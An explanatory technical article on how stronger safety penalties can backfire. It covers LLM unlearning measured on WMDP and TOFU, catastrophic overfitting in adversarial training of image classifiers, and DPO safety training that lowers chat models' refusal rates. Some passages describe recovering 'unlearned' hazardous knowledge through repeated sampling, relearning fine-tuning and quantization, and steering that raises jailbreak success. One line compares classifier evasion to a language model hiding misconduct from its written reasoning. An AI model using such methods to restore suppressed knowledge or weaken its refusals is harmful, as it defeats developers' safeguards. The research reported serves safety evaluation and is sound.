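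Developers use RMU mainly to remove hazardous knowledge, and usually test it on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with different values of c and found no turning point. A larger c tended to lower accuracy on the hazardous questions further, but it also caused a significant drop on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. At c = 6.5, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on the biology questions and only from 58.1% to 56.8% on MMLU.

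They also found that c has to exceed the natural length of the activations. From layer 11 onwards, the activations were already longer than 6.5, and RMU hardly moved them. Their variant sets the target length to a multiple of the natural one. It lowered biology accuracy to 23.7% and MMLU to 55.0% when applied at layer 7 with a multiple of five.

This may be the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness for this purpose, but accuracy on hazardous questions could not have shown over-unlearning. A model that was never trained on virology and a model that produces noise whenever virology comes up would both score about 25%. The 23.7% result is within the range that chance would produce on 1,273 questions. WMDP also doesn't come with a retrained model that could be used to tell the two cases apart.

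Such a score can hide behavior that appears when the question format changes. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested an NPO model that scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions, which is close to ideal. Given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When asked to answer in free text, it wrote gibberish.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on the purpose. If the developer only wants the model to be no help with weapons, gibberish about pathogens only makes it somewhat less useful. If a patient has asked for their records to be removed, abnormal behaviour on those records exposes them. The same increase in strength can therefore look like a trade-off on one metric and a reversal on another, which is a reason to choose the metric before the sweep. Recent work still uses both kinds of metric. *TULIP* (2026) reports TOFU's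 forget quality as well as WMDP accuracy, where closer to 25% is better.

### What repeated sampling and retraining recover

Most unlearning tests check only the model's most likely answer. Real systems usually sample, so the same question can produce different answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues' metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers reveals it.

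A rare leak quickly becomes likely as more answers are sampled. Suppose a model gives 200 answers to a question and two of them reveal the fact. A random sample of 64 of those answers has a 54% chance of including at least one leak, and a sample of 128 has an 87% chance.

On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage rose steeply with k for most methods.

| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
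|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The NPO model is 0.037 above the retrained model with one sample and 0.123 above it with 128 samples, so part of the apparent forgetting was only a lower chance of producing the fact on the first try.

The retrained model's training data never included these facts, yet for 62% of questions, at least one of 128 sampled answers is correct. These matches occur by chance, since an invented author has only so many plausible genres or fields of study. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples from the model during training and adds any leaking answers to the forget set. They present its near-zero leakage as a success, and the model still did well on retained questions. They are right if the goal is to prevent disclosure, but RULE goes too far if the goal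 is to make the model indistinguishable from a retrained one, because someone who samples 128 answers could notice that the correct one is missing.

Another way to look for knowledge that a model has suppressed but not lost is a relearning attack, which briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether the knowledge returns. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, list vulnerability to relearning among the known weaknesses of current methods. They also show that RMU and NPO work about as well with a random 5% of the forget set as with all of it, given enough training. With only 1%, RMU needed more than 70 passes through the data. That is still no more text than one pass through the full set, so the amount of training seems to matter more than the variety of examples. They attribute much of the effect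 to a small number of keywords. Models unlearned on these small subsets matched those unlearned on the full set on most tests, but may be more vulnerable to relearning.

Even compressing a model can restore unlearned knowledge. Developers often round parameters to a coarse grid to save memory. If the grid has steps of 0.1 and unlearning moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding turns both into 0.5 and the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) concentrates the changes in a few layers, where they are more likely to survive rounding. Small changes spread over the whole network avoid overshooting but are easier to undo.

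Their results also show that testing recall alone is not enough. On GPT-2, a small model, NPO left less memorised text than gradient ascent when both used a retain loss, scoring 2.14 against 4.47 on a ten-point scale. But NPO's privacy leakage was further from the retrained model's, at 8.10 against 5.04. Two newer models showed the same pattern. The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether NPO overshot. SURE, a refinement of NPO, improved both scores, to 1.60 and 3.64, so reducing recall doesn't have to worsen privacy.

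### Limiting the push

If the problem is a missing stopping point, one remedy is to estimate one. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, found that under a standard method the loss on the forget set kept rising past its level in the retrained model. Updates for one batch of forget texts also raised the loss on later batches, so a text could be partly forgotten before training reached it.

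Their method prompts another language model with a few examples of a retrained model's responses to predict the responses for the rest of the forget set. Training then penalises losses that deviate from these predictions. The method also varies the effort spent on each text. On TOFU's 5% task, it raised the forget quality of NPO with a retain loss from 0.0878 to 0.7934. Pal and colleagues warn that the score discriminates poorly above 0.1. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because with 200 questions the largest gap between the two distributions shrank only from about 12 percentage points to about 7.

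A stopping point for each text matters most when the forget set contains things the model never learned. People who ask for their data to be removed can't see what a model has memorised, so they may ask for too little or too much. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both mistakes with gradient ascent on 20 TOFU authors. The model had learned ten facts about each author. One forget set contained five of these facts per author, and the other added five facts per author that the model had never seen. The table shows the average probability the model gave to correct answers after 60 steps. All of these probabilities started above 0.99.

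| Facts tested | Forget set of learned facts only | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, in the forget set | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned, left out of the forget set | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors, to be retained | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the never-learned facts barely improved forgetting of the requested ones, but did much more damage to what the model should have kept. Kim and colleagues traced this to the gradients. Raising the loss on a memorised fact mostly affects that fact, but with an unknown fact there is no memory to remove, so the update spreads over parameters that other answers depend on. In the earlier example, an unseen article already has a loss of 3, so any increase is over-unlearning.

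When the forget set covered only some of the facts about an author, the facts left out became less likely only at about the same rate as facts about other authors, so there was no sign that the model was forgetting the person as a whole. More unlearning steps would not fix this, because they would damage the retained facts just as fast.

Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set from the model's own answers. They question the model about a person, keep the claims it repeats consistently, and unlearn those. This method can't show which document a claim came from, and it also picks up false claims if the model repeats them consistently.

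## Why can training against larger attacks remove a classifier's robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Most research uses image classifiers and lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most a fixed amount, ε. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) report that an ordinary classifier got 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right and none of the altered ones.

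Adversarial training generates altered images and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The safety metric is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. Training against stronger attacks usually raises it. But if training relies on an attack that takes little compute, robust accuracy can suddenly drop to zero because the attack stops finding images that the model misclassifies.

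### Attack size as a penalty strength

Adversarial training is a min-max problem:

minimise over w the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; w) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and ℓ the loss. The inner maximisation searches for the change to each image that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters w to reduce that loss.

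If ε is small, the loss near an image is close to a straight-line function of the change:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to colour value i. The worst change moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so each one adds ε|gᵢ|. Therefore

worst-case loss ≈ ℓ(x) + ε Σ|gᵢ|

The sum Σ|gᵢ| is the L1 norm of the input gradient. The formula therefore has the form f + λP, where f is the ordinary loss, P is the L1 norm and λ is the attack size ε.

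The formula also shows why tiny changes do so much harm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the slopes average 0.02 in size, their L1 norm is about 61, and an attack of size 8/255 adds about 1.9 to the loss, enough to cut the model's probability for the correct class from 90% to 13%.

*Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) supports the penalty view by showing that adversarial training of linear models includes LASSO and ridge regression as special cases. Both are standard methods that penalise large coefficients.

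At larger ε, the slope changes between the original image and the altered one, so the straight-line formula fails. Raising ε then changes the penalty itself as well as its weight.

### One-step and multi-step attacks

Finding the exact worst change is too hard for a large network, so developers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

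δ = ε sign(g)

This is exactly the worst change if the loss is linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and cutting any colour change that exceeds ε back to ε. Testers often run it from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result. PGD works better on a curved loss, but training with N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training.

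*Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that training against a one-step attack can be enough to make a classifier robust. Its FGSM variant reached 46.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 12 minutes of training, compared with 50.69% after 69 minutes for seven-step PGD. The paper also confirmed the robustness of a small classifier of handwritten digits, using an exact verification method to prove that for 96.8% of images, no attack of size 0.1 could succeed, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained model.

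### The collapse at larger step sizes

The variant starts from a random point within ε of the image, takes one step of size α, and limits the total change to ε. Wong and colleagues held ε at 8/255 and varied α, so α served as the penalty strength. They tested every model with the same attack, 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

Robust accuracy rose with α up to 10/255. Above 11/255, training ended with a robust accuracy of 0%, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The failure did not show in ordinary accuracy, which was 83.81% at α = 10/255 and 86.05% at α = 16/255. A model with no adversarial training also scores 0% under attack, so the failure removes the whole benefit of the penalty.

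The attacks on either side of the turning point differ very little. Because of the cut-back to ε, a larger α only slightly increases the typical change to a colour value. Andriushchenko and Flammarion derived its root-mean-square size:

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

This gives 7.1/255 at α = 10/255, where training worked, and 7.6/255 at α = 12/255, where it failed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also varied ε, using the same value for training and testing. Robust accuracy should fall somewhat as ε grows because the test gets harder. But a test only 1/255 harder can't explain why FGSM training with a random start still worked at ε = 9/255 but had 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. The table gives their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

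| Attack used in training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Training with a more accurate attack collapses at a larger ε. The 9.92% for two-step PGD has a standard deviation of 14 points, so only some runs collapsed.

### How a one-step attack stops working

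One-step attacks work well early in training because the loss is still nearly linear around each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. An 18-layer network had a gradient alignment of 0.85 at the start of training.

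FGSM training computes the loss at only one altered version of each image. Training can lower that loss by flattening the loss surface all around the image, as the developer wants, or by bending the surface so that the loss rises and then falls again between the original image and the altered one.

Suppose that t is the distance from the image in the attack direction, in units of 1/255, and the loss is

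0.2 + t(8 − t)/8

The loss is 0.2 at the original image, 2.2 at t = 4 and 0.2 again at t = 8. FGSM follows the upward slope at the image and jumps straight to t = 8, where the loss is only 0.2. PGD with steps of 2 stops at the peak at t = 4. The model therefore looks safe when FGSM tests it with a change of 8/255, but it fails against a change of 4/255. The slope at the image is still steep, so the gradient penalty in the straight-line formula hasn't fallen, but FGSM no longer measures it.

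In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run, this happened around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data). Within one epoch, accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. After that, the FGSM images were so easy that the model learned nothing about robustness from them, so nothing in training pushed it to undo the bend.

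In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different sizes. The model, which had trained at 8/255, did well against steps of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the model has learned to resist particular attack sizes.

The classifier still makes errors, but on images changed in ways that the training attack doesn't produce. This is evasion, the image-classifier counterpart of a language model that learns to keep misconduct out of its written reasoning.

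It is less clear that moving the parameters lowers the training loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's parameters every 100 batches as its robustness collapsed, along with a running average of them. The network stayed robust when it used the averaged parameters. Moving from the average to the current parameters changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% and didn't improve it overall, but it destroyed about 70% of the robustness once the collapse had begun. Pan concludes that the parameters drift in a direction that barely affects the loss.

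The drift may affect the loss more than that figure suggests. Pan's training setup uses strong label smoothing, which trains the model never to be fully confident. With the usual form of smoothing, a perfect classifier would have a loss of about 1.4 and one that guesses would have a loss of 2.3, so 7.5% is a sizeable part of the available range. On either account, the developer can't rely on the training loss as a warning.

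### Does the attack need more variety or more accuracy?

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM fails because its attacks lack variety. Without a random start, FGSM moves almost every colour value by exactly ε, so the model never trains on intermediate changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training needs changes between −ε and +ε by making ten-step PGD change every colour value by exactly +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD, so intermediate changes were unnecessary when the attack was accurate. They also ran FGSM with no random start but a smaller step of 7/255. With early stopping, its robust accuracy was 45.35%, against 45.60% for the random-start version. A random start seems to help mainly by making the attack smaller, which keeps it in the region where the straight-line approximation holds.

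Newer work has returned to the variety explanation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the restricted directions of FGSM attacks. Teymourian and colleagues also stress variety, and their method, SORA, both randomises the step size and adapts it to the curvature of the loss. But removing the randomisation lowered robust accuracy on a set of medical images only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptation lowered it to 17.23%. This favours the accuracy of the attacks over their variety as the main factor.

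### Collapse in a single-layer network

Catastrophic overfitting can happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM at ε = 10/255 to train a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which are small patterns that the network slides across the image. The network collapsed around the sixth epoch, just as the larger one did.

The network was small enough for the cause to be traced to one filter. It had become an edge detector of a kind that strongly amplifies noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other three filters. A slight change to the image switched many of the filter's outputs on or off, which changed the direction of the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

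Researchers could not find filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. Pan's results suggest that the damage is spread across these networks. Pan restored the earlier values of the 20% of parameter blocks that had changed most, but robust accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%. It had been 40.9% before the collapse.

### What early stopping and GradAlign recover

The simplest response is to stop training before the collapse. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped if accuracy suddenly dropped. At α = 16/255, stopping early raised final robust accuracy from zero to 40.38% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.05% to 70.93%.

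The attack used to monitor robustness must be strong enough to reveal a collapse. The same is true of any stronger test that developers use to monitor a penalty. During the collapse that Pan reported, the model's accuracy against a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack was defeating it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a penalty that keeps the loss surface straight enough for FGSM to work. GradAlign adds this to the FGSM loss:

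λ × (1 − gradient alignment)

At ε = 16/255, FGSM training reached 28.88% robust accuracy with GradAlign and 0% without it, while ten-step PGD training reached 33.24%. Adding GradAlign triples FGSM's training time.

Increasing GradAlign's strength, λ, also improves robustness only up to a point. At ε = 16/255, some or all runs still collapsed when λ was small. Robust accuracy was highest at λ = 2 and then declined slowly, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute to over-regularisation. This decline is much gentler than catastrophic overfitting, and any λ from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy.

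### The coefficient in TRADES

A developer can also keep the attack fixed and change how much it counts. The best-known method of this kind is TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Its objective is

loss on the original image + β × (largest change in the model's prediction under attack)

The paper writes the coefficient β as 1/λ, so a larger λ means a weaker penalty. On CIFAR-10, it estimates the largest change with ten-step PGD. The table shows part of its sensitivity test, with ε fixed at 0.031, or about 8/255.

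| β | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.53% | 91.31% |
| 1 | 44.68% | 87.01% |
| 2 | 48.22% | 85.22% |
| 3 | 49.67% | 83.82% |
| 4 | 50.25% | 82.90% |
| 5 | 50.64% | 81.72% |

Robust accuracy increased at every step, including at the four settings not shown, while ordinary accuracy fell, which is the familiar trade-off. On handwritten digits, robust accuracy levelled off at 95.65% for β = 4 and β = 5.

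Robust accuracy probably starts to fall at some β above 5. A classifier that confidently gives every image the same label never changes its prediction under attack, so at a large enough β it can have a lower objective than any classifier whose predictions change. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy would be 10%. This fall could happen even if training were perfect, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the stable predictions are correct.

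Measurements with PGD may also overstate gains in robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES sometimes produces models that look more robust than they are. The paper compares this problem to gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the model's gradients are misleading, even though the model isn't robust.

In tests of related methods with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks designed to test robustness more reliably, robust accuracy either kept rising as the penalty grew or rose and then fell. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), it rose from 49.66% to 51.33% as the coefficient increased from 2.5 to 5, without falling along the way. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) kept the TRADES coefficient at 6 and added a second penalty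 with strengths from 0.05 to 0.4. As this penalty grew, robust accuracy generally rose and then fell, peaking at a strength of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the version.

Pan reports a much steeper fall on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. One term in Pan's objective penalises differences between the model's outputs on original images and on images altered by a one-step attack. AutoAttack accuracy was 27.15% when this term had a weight of 1.25, 25.45% at 2 and 11.20% at 4. Models trained without the term averaged 25.7%, so at a weight of 4 it seems to do more harm than good. The results at 2 and 4 each come from a single run, and a run at 0.5 scored only 22.44%, so it is uncertain whether accuracy rises before it falls. Pan also chose a weight of 4 for CIFAR-10, so a weight that works well on one dataset can sharply reduce robustness on another.

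### Training for longer

Longer training can also reduce robust accuracy, even when the attack and the coefficient stay the same. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. The model keeps its robustness on the training images but gradually loses it on new ones.

Running PGD on the training images makes it easy to tell robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, the model fails on the attacked training images as well as on new ones. In robust overfitting, it still does well on the attacked training images, so the attack is finding the model's mistakes, but what the model learns from those mistakes doesn't carry over to new images.

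GradAlign prevents only catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five models with FGSM and GradAlign for increasing numbers of epochs, starting from 30. None overfit catastrophically, but longer training slightly lowered robust accuracy on test images while slightly raising ordinary accuracy. Straightening the loss surface around training images doesn't stop the model from overfitting to them. Checking robust accuracy on held-out images shows when to stop training.

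### What still fails in 2026

Developers can now usually avoid catastrophic overfitting at ε = 8/255 on standard datasets. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods under identical conditions. Several one-step methods came within a percentage point of multi-step training on CIFAR-10. One of them, LIET, reached 49.99% accuracy against AutoAttack after 2,605 seconds of training, while multi-step PGD with weight averaging reached 50.49% after 7,027 seconds.

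Some methods still fail unpredictably. ELLE, for example, averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Its average against 50-step PGD was 47.19%, so even a long PGD attack failed to reveal much of the lost robustness. Pan and Yao had already used ten-step PGD to select the best checkpoint from each run, so early stopping with that test did not solve the problem.

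Methods that work on standard photographs can also fail on other kinds of images. Teymourian and colleagues tested several on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, at ε = 8/255. N-FGSM, which adds more random noise to the one-step attack, scored 1.90% against AutoAttack, and AAER scored 1.89%. Tuning the earlier methods didn't produce a setting that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA, reached 35.54% on PathMNIST. It estimates how much of the original slope remains at the attacked image and shortens the next attack when less remains. The maximum step is 16/255 if the slope is unchanged, about 10/255 if half remains, and about 5/255 if none remains. This automatically weakens the penalty when the attack becomes inaccurate. On CIFAR-10 the method used the longest step almost throughout, but on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step.

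Pan's remedy is to restore the running average of the parameters whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the remedy and none of four collapsed with it, though a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In one run, the 8-point threshold led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, but a 10-point threshold acted one epoch later, when the average itself had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. The remedy doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too. In a run Pan describes, robustness on the test images collapsed while the score on the held-out images stayed high, and no held-out measurement that Pan tried detected the collapse.

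These 2026 results mostly concern ε = 8/255, so they provide little evidence about larger attacks. The clearest evidence about those is still from 2020, when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign at up to ε = 32/255 without a collapse. GradAlign kept the one-step attack accurate, but at 32/255 the model classified only 23% of unaltered images and 13% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

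## Can training a language model to refuse make it refuse less?

Yes, it can, even when the training loss falls as intended. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained two chat models solely to refuse dangerous requests. Gemma-2B-IT refused 80.5% of the training requests before training and 54.8% afterwards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training method compares pairs of answers, and its loss depends only on the gap between their likelihoods. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely and a worse one becomes more likely.

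### How direct preference optimisation works

Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. In safety training, the better answer is usually a refusal or some other harmless reply. In the older, two-stage method, developers first train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score well. They also penalize the language model for drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. A constant β sets the strength of this penalty.

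Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The ideal result of the two-stage method follows a known formula, and rearranging it expresses an answer's reward through the language model's own probabilities. The loss for one pair is then

−log σ(β [log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected answer, π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the model and the reference model assign to an answer y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

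Training normally starts with the model equal to the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training makes the preferred answer e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely and the rejected answer e¹⁰ times less likely, the bracket is 20 and the loss is 0.13. Both values are the same if the preferred answer instead becomes e¹⁰ times less likely and the rejected one e³⁰ times less likely. In that case, other answers must gain the probability that these two have lost, and the loss does not determine which ones.

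The reference model doesn't prevent this, because its probabilities are constants. They set the starting gap between the two answers but don't keep either answer's probability from changing.

### When refusals lose probability to compliance

Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the loss falls but the preferred answers become less likely. This is harmless if the probability moves to answers that mean the same thing, such as a refusal in different words.

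The first experiments tested the simplest case, training a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" took its place. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity or on interference between training examples, but it can happen without either, since it occurred here with a single example and one-word answers.

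The cause is how a model chooses its next word. It computes an internal state h, a list of numbers, and scores each word by multiplying h with that word's vector. Higher scores give higher probabilities. For one-word answers, the gap in the DPO loss is the difference between two scores, so training moves h in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" both express negation, and the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share.

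Suppose "No" has the vector (2, 1), "Never" has (3, −1) and "Yes" has (−3, 1), where the first number roughly represents negation. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). Adding this difference to h leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" by 5 and raises the score of "Yes" by 5. In the table, h starts at (1.5, 1), the word vectors stay fixed and the vocabulary contains only these three words.

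| Moves | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | under 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.4% | 8% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 8% | under 0.1% | 92% | 0.31 |

The first move does what the developer wants and the second ruins it, but the loss falls both times, so a developer watching only the loss would keep training.

The safety experiment had the same structure on a larger scale. Razin and colleagues took dangerous requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and had each model write two answers to every request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. Both chat models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Most of the training therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another,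 much like preferring "No" to "Never". This made the preferred refusals less likely and compliant answers more likely. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the training requests and on held-out ones.

Razin and colleagues trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases.

This result fits evasion best among the three causes of reversals, because training lowered the loss while the harm appeared in answers outside the training pairs. But the experiment compares training with no training and doesn't vary a coefficient, so it can't show whether a gentler version of the same training would have made the models safer.

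### Choosing pairs that differ

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts displacement. Let S₊ be the sum of the model's internal states just before each word of the preferred answer, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. To test the score, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset, with each set drawn from a different part of the CHES ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

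CHES tends to be higher when the rejected answer is the longer one, so the filtering used a length-adjusted version. Training the chat models on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, most of which paired a refusal with a non-refusal, raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again. This resembles a safety metric that improves and then worsens as the penalty gets stronger, except that the added pairs differ in kind from the first ones, so the quality of the data changes along with the amount.

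Another fix is to add an ordinary training loss on the preferred answer, which directly discourages its probability from falling. This also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Later work shows that displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight open models on preference pairs built from safety labels. They tracked the preferred answers during training in one model, Gemma-2, where DPO made those answers much less likely. Yet across all eight models, DPO gave some of the best resistance to harmful requests, though it also led to more refusals of harmless ones. The safety labels probably explain the difference from the earlier result. When a pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one, training the model away from the unsafe answer also trains it away from compliance, so the lost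 probability is likely to go to other refusals.

The paper's method, Suan, adds a penalty that is lowest when each answer has the same probability as under the reference model. This constrains the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately, which DPO doesn't do. The preferred answers kept their probability, and models trained with Suan resisted harmful requests almost as well as those trained with DPO while refusing fewer harmless ones.

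Overlapping internal vectors can also weaken refusal without any training. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's internal state while it runs, to make some behaviour more or less common. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered models on traits such as self-awareness and measured how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. Steering raised the success rate from 24.5% to 35.0% for one seven-billion-parameter model and from 1.5% to 12.5% for another of similar size. Removing a single learned component from the vectors lowered the first model's rate to 15.7%, below its rate without steering, and kept most of the intended effect. These figures compare steered models with unsteered ones, so they don't show how the success rate changes as steering gets stronger.

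### What a perfect penalty would do

DPO has no explicit charge for unsafe answers. In BSO, Nguyen and colleagues add one by using the reward r − C·s, where r is an answer's helpfulness and s is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. With the usual charge for drifting from the reference model, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp((r − C·s)/β)

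Raising C from 0 multiplies the weight of every unsafe answer by e^(−C/β) and doesn't change the weights of safe answers. The odds of an unsafe answer are therefore multiplied by the same factor, so they can only fall as C grows.

The best policy's rate of unsafe answers also falls very quickly as the penalty C grows. Suppose β = 0.1 and the best policy with no penalty would answer unsafely 40% of the time. At C = 0.5 the rate is 0.4%, and at C = 5 it is less than one in 10²¹.

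Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, prove a general bound. If the reference model gives a safe answer at least a share δ of the time, the unsafe probability is at most ε whenever C is at least

(r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest helpfulness rewards. With β = 0.1, δ = 10% and ε = 0.1%, C has to exceed the range of rewards by only about 0.9.

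### Changing the data instead of the coefficient

As C approaches infinity, any safe answer ranks above any unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. A developer can get that ordering by editing the training pairs, without putting a large number into the loss. SafeDPO starts from pairs labelled by helpfulness and treats them as follows.

- If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
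- If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

The first version of the paper, *SafeDPO* (2025), describes this as a penalty method with an infinite coefficient. Kim and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO on the edited pairs has the same loss as DPO on the preferences that an infinite penalty would produce.

They also add an optional margin Δ between safe and unsafe answers, which is what C becomes in the simplest version of BSO. In theory, Δ doesn't change the best policy, which already gives unsafe answers zero probability, but in practice it makes training push harder and for longer on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of harmless answers was high at Δ = 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Helpfulness got worse at Δ = 50.

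Adding the same margin to DPO without the swaps shows how much the edited data matters. The table gives the share of harmless answers for three other ways of choosing the pairs.

| Training pairs | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful answer preferred | 38.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% |
| Same, minus pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 50.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
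| More harmless answer preferred | 76.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |

A larger margin helped in every row, with no sign of a turning point, but none of the results reached SafeDPO's 97.2% at Δ = 10. In the first row, some pairs still have an unsafe answer marked as preferred to a safe one. A margin of 10 cuts the initial weight of such a pair from 0.5 to about 0.00005, so the model learns almost nothing from it. SafeDPO swaps the two answers, so the model learns to prefer the safe one.

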